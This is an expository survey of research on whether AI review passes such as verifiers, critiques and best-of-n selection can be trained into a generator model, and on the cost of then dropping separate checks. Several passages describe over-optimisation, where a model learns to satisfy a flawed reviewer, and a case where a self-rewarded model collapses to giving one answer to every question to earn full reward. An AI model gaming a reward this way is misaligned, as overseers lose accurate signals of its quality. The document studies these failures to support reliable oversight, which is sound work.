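# Can review be trained into an AI model, and can separate checks then be dropped?

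## What a review pass does, and what dropping it would mean

AI systems that write code, prove theorems or summarise research often work in two steps. A model, called the generator, writes a draft, and a reviewer judges it before anyone uses it. The reviewer can be a person, a second model, the same model in a fresh call, or an ordinary program. The reviewer may send the draft back during this separate step, called a review pass. Review passes often improve the result, but they take time and computation on every output. Developers therefore have reason to ask whether training the generator once could make its first answers as good as reviewed ones, and whether they could then remove the separate review.

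### Draft, critique, revision, verdict

Suppose a shop asks a model to add discount codes to its checkout page. The generator writes forty lines that work when a customer enters a code once. The reviewer reads the change and writes a critique, which explains what is wrong with it. In this case, a customer who reloads the page gets the discount a second time. The generator revises the code so that each order records the codes already used. The reviewer reads the new version, finds no other problems and accepts it. A reviewer that accepts or rejects work is a verifier, whether or not it adds comments.

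Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia runs this loop on research problems. According to Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, Aletheia's verifier sends correct solutions to the user and those that need minor fixes to a reviser. If a solution is critically flawed, the generator starts over.

In a few fields, the reviewer can be an exact checker, a program whose acceptance guarantees a stated property. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a team of model agents that write proofs for Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. When Coq rejects a proof, an agent receives the error message and the goal still to be proved, then revises and resubmits until Coq accepts the proof or the attempts run out. Aria proved 4,257 lemmas this way in about 380 hours of model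 time, without human intervention. The guarantee covers only the property as stated, so Coq will accept a valid proof of a lemma even if the lemma is badly worded.

No program can certify that a research summary is fair, or that the discount code does everything the shop wanted. A person or a model has to review such work, and both make mistakes. How the draft is presented to the reviewer seems to matter a good deal. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, gave Aletheia a separate verification step because they had seen a model recognise, in that step, flaws it had overlooked while generating. They guess that training may reward bluffing, or that a long stretch of working may lend misleading support to a wrong solution. Rethlas, a proof system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), goes further and shows its verifier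 only the finished proof and the references, not how the generator reached the proof.

A fresh start does not make a reviewer independent, though. In early versions of the proof system in *QED* (2026), separate calls to one model wrote and verified the proofs, and the verifying call still often missed subtle flaws in that model's own work. A blind-spot error is one that a given reviewer accepts as readily as correct work. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) reports a possible case from a system that searched for a proof of an open problem, where one verifier approved three claimed solutions that another model rejected. Three cases are too few to establish a blind spot, but with that verifier alone the system would have announced a solution three times. The system required three verifiers to agree, and in 10 of 12 rounds one of them returned an error or unreadable output, which the software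 counted as a rejection even though it contained no judgment of the proof.

### Better outputs, and a verdict on each one

A review pass improves the work and records which drafts the reviewer doubted. Discussions of whether training can replace review tend to leave out that record.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts and 100 of them are wrong. Its first-pass accuracy (called pass@1 in papers), the share of tasks it gets right in one attempt without review, is 90%. A reviewer then catches 60 of the wrong drafts and wrongly flags 45 good ones.

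| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Good drafts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

If the generator repairs all 60 flagged errors and leaves the 45 good drafts no worse, 40 errors remain, an error rate of 4%. Suppose training produces a model whose first attempts are also wrong 4% of the time. The average quality is then the same, but the review pass has also separated 105 flagged drafts, of which 57% were wrong before repair, from 895 unflagged ones, of which 4.5% are wrong. An editor with time to read 105 of the original drafts would find 60 errors among the flagged ones, compared with ten or eleven in a random selection from the full thousand. The trained model's 1,000 answers come with no flags. A random 105 of them would contain about four errors, and the editor would have to read all 1,000 to find all 40.

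The list includes only the errors the reviewer caught, so even a perfect repair leaves the other 40 in the accepted drafts. These are unmarked and as hard to find as the trained model's 40. Some will be blind-spot errors, and others will be slips that the same reviewer might catch on a second reading.

But repair is rarely perfect, and when it isn't, the list is worth much more. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this for ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They rebuilt the state of the machine at the first complete solution in each run and graded it with the official test, then compared the result with the agent's own check. The checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions and failed to pass about 10% of the right ones. The agents repaired only 49% of the errors they detected. These agents were checking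 their own work in the same session, so the figures may not carry over to a separate reviewer, but the figures do make the example more realistic. If the generator repairs 30 of its 60 flagged errors, 70 remain, and 30 of those are in the flagged pile, where an editor can find them or hold them back. A model trained to a 7% error rate would leave as many errors on average, but the editor would have no flagged pile to work from.

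How reliable an "accept" is also depends on how often the generator is wrong. In the same experiment, only 52% of the solutions that passed the agent's own check were correct, mainly because so many were wrong to begin with (roughly seven in ten, as the published rates imply). With the same rates of detection and false alarm on the 1,000 drafts above, where one in ten is wrong, about 95% of accepted drafts would be correct.

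Verdicts are useful even if nobody repairs the rejected drafts. Keeping only the 895 accepted drafts raises the share that is right from 90% to 95.5%. This 5.5-point gain is a generation-verification gap, which is how much better the outputs are when a verifier selects or reweights them than when the generator is sampled once. However, it leaves 105 tasks without an answer, including 45 whose drafts were right.

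Aletheia's developers deliberately accept fewer solutions in exchange for greater accuracy. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Feng and colleagues report, the agent returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those it returned were right. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two versions of the agent on FirstProof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' current research. Both versions gave no solution on the same four problems, either by reporting that they had none or by running out of time. The developers suspect that many researchers would give up some problem-solving power for accuracy, since few experts are free to check proofs. The filter still let through a flawed solution to problem 7, where a further review pass rated one version's solution as fixable and revised it, but experts found the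 result critically flawed.

### Distillation and quality labels

Distillation trains a model to give directly the outputs that a slower or better-informed procedure produced. For the discount code, the training example would pair the shop's request with the final, corrected program, leaving out the faulty draft and the critique. After many such examples, the model should write code that handles a page reload correctly without anyone mentioning it.

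In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information, such as a critique, in its prompt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Their model answers a question, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes its response to the question alone more like its good second answers. The critiques are used only during training, because users want a good answer on the first try. Practice at revising is not enough to produce one. When the researchers only rewarded the model over both turns, its second answers improved but its first answers barely did.

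Training also has to separate outputs worth imitating from those that are not. A quality label is a judgement, used for training or testing, of whether an output is good. It may record that a program passed its tests, that a person preferred one summary to another, or that a reviewer accepted a draft. Many labels mark an output only as right or wrong, without showing where the fault is. A full demonstration contains the whole answer but is expensive to collect. Song and colleagues place critiques between such labels and full demonstrations, because a critique can point to the faulty line without anyone having to write the correct program.

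The reviewer's mistakes enter the training through its labels. A developer who trains on the accepted drafts in the table trains the model on 40 wrong drafts and discards 45 good ones. Training harder on a reviewer's score can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who worked on OpenAI's code reviewer, warn that a generator trained to satisfy its reviewer may produce overly cautious or stylised code. They keep the reviewer that scores training separate from the one that programmers see, partly because of this risk and partly because the two jobs tolerate different errors. A training check can be over-sensitive, but programmers who get too many false alarms stop using the tool. The deployed reviewer should therefore comment only when the expected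 saving outweighs the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm of a false alarm.

### Three meanings of "dropping the check"

A developer who announces that a model no longer needs review may have moved the checking elsewhere, stopped it, or reduced it. Evidence for one of these changes is poor evidence for another.

Moving the review into the model means the separate call disappears and the model checks its answer within its own reasoning, the working that current models write out before they reply. Much of the computation remains, and the user normally receives an answer without a verdict. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied such checking in eight reasoning models of that time on five sets of mathematics problems. They found the point at which each model first had an answer and followed what came after. More than 90% of the later re-examinations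 left the answer unchanged. These re-examinations made up between 17% and 48% of the text that the models generated and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The command-line agents that Luo and colleagues studied gained far more, an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one. One likely reason is that those agents could run their programs and read the error messages, while a model that rereads its own algebra gets no new evidence. The agents also had many more wrong first solutions to improve on.

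If the check is dropped, the model answers and nothing examines the answer, inside the model or outside it. The final accuracy is then the accuracy of the first answer. Some evidence suggests that training in checking raises first-answer accuracy. When Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions with more re-examination in them, accuracy rose by about 4 points, nearly all of it from better first answers. Luo and colleagues trained three models only on a stronger model's checking and repairing, and first solutions improved by 5.5 points on average. The gain made after the first solution also grew, by 7.2 points, so skipping the check would lose more accuracy after the training than before it.

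Thinning out the review pass means reviewing only a sample of the outputs. If a perfect reviewer reads 100 of the trained model's 1,000 answers, it should find about four errors. This gives a rough estimate of the error rate but does nothing about the errors in the other 900 answers. The sample need not be random. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service that customers can enable only for chosen code repositories, and that assigns more reviewing agents to large or complex changes than to trivial ones. Focusing on risky work should catch more errors per review, but the error rate among the reviewed changes then no longer estimates the overall rate.

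### Origins of the idea, and its present urgency

The idea of building a slow, supervised procedure around a model and then training the model to imitate it goes back to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). The paper addresses tasks, such as setting economic policy, for which neither a program nor a person can supply a reliable training signal. In its scheme, iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict this assisted system's answer directly (distillation), and the improved model helps with the next round. In the experiments, a hand-written algorithm replaced the person on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the model learned nearly as fast as it did from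 the true answers. The trained model answers without splitting the question, but throughout training it was less accurate on its own than the assisted system it was imitating. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant that keeps some of the supervision, in which the assisted system oversees the model whenever the model changes. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) brought critique and revision into the training of a chat assistant, which learned from its own corrected answers.

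The question has since become practical because models write more than people can read. At Anthropic the amount of code per engineer rose 200% in a year, and its customers report that their own developers are stretched thin and skim many changes instead of reading them properly. The company's automated review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25 per change, so a team submitting hundreds of changes a week would spend thousands of dollars. Mathematicians face a similar shortage of reviewers. Feng and colleagues consulted seven experts on a single FirstProof solution, and two of them still considered it incomplete. However, Trębacz and colleagues found that their automated reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation that the generator had used. Where people only skim, automated review may be the one close reading a change receives,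 and a team that removes it would be relying on the generator alone.

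## Theory: how much of a review can be trained into a model

A reviewer may choose between drafts, point out errors, look up sources or run a program. Theorists have mostly studied choosing, because the mathematics is simple enough to work out exactly. Through training, a model can learn much of a reviewer's ability to choose, but it may also learn the reviewer's mistakes. Other parts of a review depend on facts that do not exist until after training.

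### Choosing the best of n drafts

In best-of-n sampling, a generator writes n drafts for the same task, each in a fresh call, and a reviewer ranks them and keeps the best. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a short argument for how often the chosen draft would beat one more draft from the same generator. If the generator writes n + 1 drafts and one is set aside at random, that draft has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best, because all the drafts come from the same source. Otherwise, the best draft is among the n that the reviewer sees, and the reviewer picks it. The chosen draft therefore beats the one set aside with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for four drafts and 94% for sixteen.

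But the reviewer's own ranking decides what counts as a win. A reviewer that always preferred the longest draft would also reach 94%, and that would guarantee only longer drafts. The formula also assumes that no two drafts tie. Suppose a verifier can only accept or reject, it accepts half of all drafts, and a tie counts as half a win. Its pick from four drafts then has a win rate of 72%, and the rate can't exceed 75% however many drafts it chooses from.

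To write the chosen draft directly, a model would have to shift its probabilities by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose a draft is better than a share u of everything the generator writes. The reviewer picks it only if the other n − 1 drafts are all worse, which happens with probability u^(n−1). Since any of the n drafts could be the one picked, choosing multiplies the draft's probability by n·u^(n−1). With four drafts, the best outputs become four times as likely and a middling one (u = 0.5) half as likely. With sixteen, the best become sixteen times as likely and a middling one 1/2,048 as likely.

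The usual measure of how far a trained model has moved from the original is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has risen. Developers watch it because a model that has moved only a little has probably kept its other abilities. Here the factor is n·u^(n−1), and log u averages −1/n over the chosen drafts, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms. For n = 4 this is 0.64, which means a typical output is about 1.9 times as likely as it was under the original model. For n = 16 it is 1.84, which means a typical output is about 6.3 times as likely. Going from four drafts to sixteen adds 14 points to the win rate and nearly triples the divergence.

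Researchers had long treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. The formula is nearly exact when there are no ties and any particular output is improbable, as with a long essay. The model barely has to change when the drafts are mostly identical, as with "What is the capital of France?", because the reviewer has little to choose from.

### Distilling the choice

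Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained models to write in a single attempt the draft a reviewer would choose from several. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that after one round of this training, the model is at most as good as the best of n drafts from the original model. Further rounds can improve it more. If each new draft is as good as the best of four old ones, the best of four new drafts is as good as the best of sixteen old ones. Each round multiplies the effective number of drafts, so ten rounds with two drafts each would match a choice among 1,024.

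In Sessa and colleagues' experiments on summarising news articles, the reviewer's score levelled off early when the model imitated a fixed best-of-n choice, and kept rising when the target was updated along with the model. Google DeepMind used a version of the method to train several of its open Gemma models. But a rising score is evidence of rising quality only if the reviewer ranks drafts correctly at every level of quality, including drafts far better than any it has seen. Sessa and colleagues warn that a large enough n leads to over-optimisation.

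Speed is one reason to distil best-of-n sampling into a model. A voice assistant that samples this way cannot start speaking until it has generated all n replies. To avoid this delay, the system described in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compares replies during training instead. Its developers took the weakest replies in real dialogues, generated alternatives, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring alternative to the lowest.

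A developer who plans to keep the reviewer should train the generator differently from one who plans to drop it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes methods that train a model for use with best-of-n sampling. Such a model learns to mix its safest responses with more varied ones, since the reviewer will discard the failures. Without the reviewer, some of those failures would reach users, so it makes sense to decide before training whether to keep it.

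### Measuring what a real reviewer adds

Real reviewers rank imperfectly, so their usefulness has to be measured against the truth. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap* (a different group from the one that trained on text critiques), turned the generation-verification gap into a formal quantity. Write J(f) for the average true quality of the outputs of a generator f. A verifier g scores each draft, and a rule w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Multiplying each draft's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each question again sum to one, gives a new distribution, f[w(g)]. The gap is the difference in quality:

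gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f)

If training copies the reweighted distribution perfectly, the model's first answers improve by the full gap, and if the copy falls short by ε, they improve by the gap minus ε. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. If the 1,000 drafts in the earlier example had all been attempts at one task, the gap of 5.5 points would be a relative gap of 55%.

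Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models, mostly with each model judging its own work. Every model answered each question 128 times and judged each answer once. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the smallest models could not improve themselves. The relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in the original training. In one family, when the models judged answers by writing a short justification and a score, it rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion, with a dip in between. Above 4 billion parameters, the absolute gap stayed near two points, partly because the larger models had fewer errors left to remove. The trend was much less reliable in models already trained to follow instructions, some of which may have been through a similar process before release.

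The form of the verdict mattered as much as the size of the model. The researchers had a model with 14 billion parameters judge its own answers, then kept the 20% to which it gave the highest probability of being "Correct". Accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the model gave a one-word verdict, but rose by 1.7 points when it also wrote a justification. When different models generated and verified the answers, filtering improved accuracy more with a stronger verifier and less with a stronger generator, presumably because a strong generator's remaining errors are harder to spot.

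The kind of task made an even larger difference. On 3,610 trivia questions, filtering improved every model's results by less than a point or made them worse. A task that is easy to check by rule, such as a four-by-four sudoku puzzle, may still be hard for a given model to check. Most models gained nothing from filtering on these puzzles, but one with 72 billion parameters went from 9% correct to 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of checked mathematics during training but few checked sudokus, so only the largest can work out how to check one.

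The trivia result seems to conflict with a finding by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre in *The Future of Facts* (2026) that models learn to recognise a fact before they can produce it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and recognition came first in every case. They saw the same pattern in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

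However, the researchers supplied those incorrect scores, whereas Song and colleagues had the models judge their own answers. GPT 5.4 would probably reject its own wrong scores less often, because a model proposes scores that it already rates as plausible. If it rejected them just as often, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. The gap that Davidson and colleagues measured usually closed with enough exposure to a fact, so developers can often train in this kind of knowledge by adding data about the fact.

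In principle, a model can learn to verify answers very well without learning to generate them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. They scored each route by comparing the probability the model assigned to it with the probability assigned before training. On new networks, the model ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but it never produced a correct route when asked for one.

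Razin and colleagues proved that a model can learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones without becoming able to write correct ones reliably. To judge well, the model only has to make correct answers more likely by some constant factor than they were in the original model. If the original model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer, a tenfold increase is enough to separate right from wrong, but the model will still almost never write a correct answer. A developer can therefore train a reviewer's judgement into the generator's own weights and see no improvement in its first answers.

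### Sharpening

When a model reviews its own drafts and trains on the ones it prefers, it gains no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the model can still improve because this training makes its existing knowledge easier to reach. They call the process sharpening, which means shifting probability towards the responses that the model itself scores most highly.

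Huang and colleagues' main example uses the simplest possible score, the probability that the model assigns to a complete response. A model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, so it can easily miss its own most probable response. Suppose 60% of its drafts begin with "Yes" and split evenly among six different explanations, while 40% begin with "No" and all continue in the same way. The "No" response is the most likely, at 40% against 10% for each of the others. But a model that always picks the most likely next word starts with "Yes", so it never produces the "No" response. A set of ten random drafts includes the "No" response 99.4% of the time, and comparing the probabilities of whole responses then identifies it as the most likely. Training the model on responses selected this way makes "No" its usual first answer. They show that once a response has more than half of the total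 probability, choosing the most likely word at each step always finds it.

The theory depends on three conditions. First, the responses that the model scores highly must be good. Huang and colleagues tested this by choosing among 50 drafts on six tasks, and the highest-probability draft was often, but not always, more accurate than the response built word by word. Second, the original model must produce the best response often enough for sampling to find it, a condition called coverage. In the worst case, the number of drafts needed is proportional to one over that response's probability, so a response that appears once in a thousand drafts takes about a thousand drafts to find. Reinforcement learning that explores deliberately can sometimes need fewer, but only if the class of models has a suitable structure. Third, the trained model must be able to represent the improved distribution. This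 can fail because finding the most probable response is computationally intractable in the worst case.

Coverage also limits outside reviewers if they only choose among drafts. If a generator is right 1% of the time and writes sixteen drafts per task, even a perfect reviewer will find a correct draft on only about 15% of tasks, because the other tasks have none. A reviewer who also writes a critique or a worked solution can supply what the drafts lack.

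Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test of this limit in *Phantom Gains*, training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for three rounds. They examined 22 competition problems that the original model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three forms of self-training reliably improved results on zero to two of these problems, depending on the run, while training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11. One of the self-training forms kept only solutions whose final answer was correct, so even a verifier with access to the true answers did not help much. When they applied the same test to repeated runs of the untrained model, they found no false improvements. On the ten problems that the original model had never solved, the difference between the methods was too small to be conclusive. The training was also short and covered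 one family of models, so longer self-training might do better.

In the same experiment, one form of self-training raised mean accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 problems near the edge of the model's ability, but 106 problems that the model used to solve more than half the time fell below that level. Repeated tests of the model before self-training typically showed only eight such apparent losses. A developer who compared only average scores before and after training would miss these losses, and so might a reviewer who had come to trust the model on those problems.

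### When the reviewer has nothing left to catch

Song and colleagues also repeated the cycle of judging and training. On GSM8K the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in models of different sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model started with 53% of its answers right and a gap of 4 points, so the gap could close while a large share of its answers were still wrong.

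A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose 30% of a generator's drafts are correct, 65% have visible errors and 5% have blind-spot errors. The reviewer accepts 80% of the correct drafts and of those with blind-spot errors, but only 20% of those with visible errors. Developers then train the generator on the accepted drafts. For simplicity, assume its new drafts have the same mix as the ones it trained on. Out of every 100 drafts in the first round, the reviewer accepts 24 correct ones, 13 with visible errors and 4 with blind-spot errors. Of these 41 accepted drafts, 58.5% are correct, so the next round starts with drafts that are 58.5% correct.

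| | Correct | Visible errors | Blind-spot errors | Gain from filtering once more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 65.0% | 5.0% | 28.5 points |
| After round 1 | 58.5% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 18.3 points |
| After round 2 | 76.8% | 10.4% | 12.8% | 6.5 points |
| After round 3 | 83.3% | 2.8% | 13.9% | 1.8 points |
| Limit | 85.7% | 0% | 14.3% | 0 points |

Here, three rounds of training raise the share of correct first answers from 30% to 83%, but they also make the old reviewer nearly useless. It still rejects about 22% of the drafts, but 77% of those are correct, compared with 85% of the drafts it accepts. In the limit, rejected and accepted drafts are equally likely to be correct, so a verdict carries no information. A developer who tested whether the review pass still helped would find that it did not, and might conclude that the model no longer needs review, even though one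 answer in seven would still be wrong.

At the start there was one blind-spot error for every six correct drafts, and filtering both at the same rate never changes that ratio. A second reviewer with different blind spots can change it. Suppose this reviewer also accepts 80% of correct drafts, but only 20% of the errors the first one misses. Filtering the final model's output through the second reviewer would raise accuracy from 85.7% to 96%.

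The second reviewer may not have to be a different model. Song and colleagues found that several ways of asking the same model for a verdict overlapped surprisingly little. For one 72-billion-parameter model, three methods each produced a gap of 2 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.65. Another option is to train the verifier on something the generator never sees. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a verifier taught by a copy of itself with access to the correct solutions helped generators improve beyond the level where ordinary training stalls.

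The calculation assumes that the reviewer's acceptance rates stay fixed and that training copies the accepted mix exactly. Neither assumption holds in practice. A real model generalises from its examples, so training that removes visible errors may also remove some blind-spot errors with the same cause. For example, a programmer who learns to guard against page reloads may also stop making a related mistake that no reviewer had noticed. But a small, consistent reviewer bias towards blind-spot errors is enough to cause over-optimisation. If the reviewer accepts 90% of these errors and 80% of correct work, accuracy peaks at about 79% after three rounds and then falls. After sixteen rounds, blind-spot errors outnumber correct answers.

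Experiments support the general picture, though not the exact figures. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers that a fixed, stronger model had accepted. On some questions, the trained model settled on wrong answers that the stronger model marked as correct. As a result, the share of questions with at least one right answer among many attempts fell, even as single attempts improved. When the researchers instead filtered the answers against the true ones, the share did not fall.

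A model's accuracy can collapse when it is trained on its own verdicts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own 32 answers to each mathematics problem. At first, its accuracy on new problems rose about as fast as with rewards based on the true answers. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model ended up giving almost the same final answer to every question, which earns the full reward because all 32 answers agree.

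### Facts that arrive too late

A review often helps because the reviewer gathers new information by running the tests, opening the cited source or looking at how the rest of the codebase uses a function. Suppose the shop's discount code has to call a payment library that exists in two versions. Half of all shops have each version, and no single program works with both. If the request does not mention the version, the generator's first attempt will work in at most half of the shops. More training on corrected programs cannot change this, because the model has no way to tell which version a shop has. A reviewer that runs the program will find out within seconds whether it works.

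The same reasoning applies to any fact missing from both the weights and the request. The generator produces the same distribution of answers whatever the fact is, so it can do no better than the best fixed guess. Training can teach it to ask for the fact or look it up before writing, but it still has to do so each time.

A model can learn requirements that stay the same, even if nobody writes them down. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) examines this in agents that control robots and improve through practice. Showing the agents the checker's criteria helped only with rules that the instructions left out and that failed attempts did not reveal. Where the criteria matched the instructions, the agents learned equally well from knowing only whether they had succeeded. Training can't give a model this morning's test results, but it can teach the model that a shop always wants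 prices rounded down, although adding that rule to the request would be easier.

A reviewer model's knowledge can also go out of date. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct. A model in that state, used as a reviewer, will pass outdated claims until someone gives it a current source.

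### Computation that does not fit in a direct answer

Some reviews need many steps in sequence. A person checking a long proof needs the result of one line before going on to the next, and a programmer may see a second bug only after fixing the first. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, the drafts do not depend on each other, so a computer can write them all at once. Huang and colleagues make this distinction when they defend the assumption that a model can learn to imitate a best-of-n choice. They cite theoretical results that serial computation, in which each step needs the one before, cannot be compressed in the same way.

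A language model has a fixed number of layers, so if it must answer immediately, it can carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the last. Training changes what each layer computes but does not add layers. A model might learn from a thousand reviewed examples what a correct answer to a long calculation looks like and still be unable to do a new calculation without writing down intermediate steps.

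This limit is less strict than it sounds, because results of this kind usually rest on conjectures about computational complexity and concern problems that can grow without bound. For problems of a fixed size, a deeper network may have enough layers, or the model may have learned a shortcut. Most of the work that people send for review has never been analyzed this way, so nobody can say in advance which parts of a given review can't be trained into a model.

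A reasoning model can get around the limit more directly. It makes another pass through the network for each word of reasoning it writes, and later words can build on earlier ones. This is a good argument against the claim that training cannot replace a long review, but training supplies only the skill of reviewing, and the model still has to review every answer.

Longer reasoning does not supply missing facts, however. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of commercial models, the share of facts the models got right hardly changed. But a reasoning model that can run programs and open files could find out which payment library the shop has, just as a separate reviewer would.

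Blind-spot errors are harder to deal with this way. Extra reasoning may uncover mistakes that a quick reading misses, and a failed test may reveal one that reading alone would not. But if the model misinterprets the shop's requirements, its tests are likely to contain the same mistake, and the faulty program will pass them.

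## Training experiments: learning from accepted work and from critiques

Researchers have trained review into models in two main ways. Some train the model on drafts that a verifier has accepted. Others use critiques during training but not after deployment. Both methods can greatly improve small models' first answers, at least on tasks similar to the training tasks. Few experiments compare these answers with reviewed ones, so it is harder to say whether they are as good.

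### Training on accepted drafts

In the simplest method, the generator attempts each practice task several times and a verifier checks every attempt. The developer discards the rejected attempts and trains the generator to produce the accepted ones from the task alone. The developer then tests the generator on new tasks to see whether its first attempts have improved.

Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, followed this recipe with an exact checker. The tasks were block-stacking puzzles in which something changes partway through a plan and the model has to write a new list of moves. A program called VAL accepts the list only if the moves are legal and reach the goal. The generator was Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model that can reason at length before answering ("thinking" mode) or answer straight away. In thinking mode, it had up to eight attempts at each of 32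 practice puzzles and found a valid plan for 24. Salas then trained the same model to write the first valid plan for each of those 24 puzzles without thinking.

On 80 new puzzles, the model without thinking solved one before training and 57 after. Before training, 71 of its 80 answers were already in the right format, so poor formatting does not explain the low starting score. Salas repeated the training with eight new random seeds and tested each resulting model three times. These models solved between 45 and 70 puzzles, averaging 58, while the untrained model solved one every time.

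The trained model also did much better than thinking mode, solving 57 of the 80 puzzles (71%) compared with 30 when thinking mode had one attempt at each. The trained model had learned only from thinking mode's own plans, but VAL had picked those plans from up to eight attempts. On the practice puzzles, thinking mode succeeded 41% of the time on the first attempt and 75% of the time within eight. The trained model therefore came close, in one quick attempt, to the success rate of thinking, checking and trying again, although on different puzzles.

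The trained model was also much faster, taking about 1.2 seconds per plan, compared with 66 seconds for a single attempt in thinking mode. It generated about 37 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of about 3,200. After about 130 new puzzles, the tokens saved would equal those spent on collecting the 24 plans, not counting the computation used for training.

But the full procedure also shows which puzzles it has failed to solve. Without VAL, nobody would know which of the trained model's plans were the 23 invalid ones. Salas keeps VAL after training. The model proposes a plan and VAL checks it against the stated requirements. If the plan fails, the model tries again or the puzzle goes to another system or a person. Running VAL presumably takes little computation compared with generating the plan, so dropping it would save very little.

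Collecting the plans required thinking mode. In an earlier trial, Salas gave Qwen3-14B eight attempts at each of 24 puzzles with thinking off, and VAL accepted none of its plans. Phi-4 did no better. The theory's coverage condition was therefore not met, because without accepted drafts there is nothing to train on. A stronger teacher can supply the missing plans. After training on 24 valid plans from a separate reasoning model, Phi-4 solved 51 of 80 puzzles, up from 2.

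Salas also repeated the cycle of attempting, checking and training on artificial scheduling tasks. The model solved 9 of 48 new tasks before the first round, 21 after it, 33 after the second and 35 after the third. The last gain was too small to meet the standard Salas had set in advance for a real improvement.

### How much the filter matters

These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the verifier's choices and how much from practice of any kind. To find out, Salas built three training sets from the 52 correctly formatted plans that thinking mode had written for the 24 practice puzzles. Each set had one plan per puzzle. VAL selected the plans for the first set, the model selected them for the second without seeing VAL's verdicts, and the third used randomly chosen plans. The sets contained 24, 20 and 15 valid plans, respectively.

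In the first training run, the resulting models solved 102, 69 and 55 of 160 new puzzles. The verifier's large lead did not recur reliably when Salas repeated the comparison with eight more seeds. VAL's set did clearly better than the model's own choices in two of those runs and clearly worse in one, with no clear difference in the other five. Success rates over the eight runs averaged 39% for VAL's set, 36% for the model's own and 27% for the random one. Even the advantage over random choice fell just short of the standard of reliability that Salas had set beforehand.

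The test was poorly suited to detecting a difference. Only 11 of the 24 puzzles offered a choice between plans, and the model's own choices were already valid for 20 of the 24. VAL also affected all three sets, because a puzzle entered the pool only if VAL had accepted a plan for it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that filtering does not matter, though it is good evidence that one training run cannot settle the question. It also shows that a model can learn a good deal from a flawed training set. Nine of the 24 randomly chosen plans were invalid, yet the models trained on that set solved 27% of the puzzles, while the untrained model had solved one in 160.

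Filtering made a clearer difference in *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026), which used no exact checker. Models wrote solutions to questions in mathematics, science and programming, judged them without being given the right answers or running any code, and trained on the ones they accepted. A model with 4 billion parameters got worse on both programming tests after training on all its programming solutions, but improved on both after training only on those that had passed its own checks.

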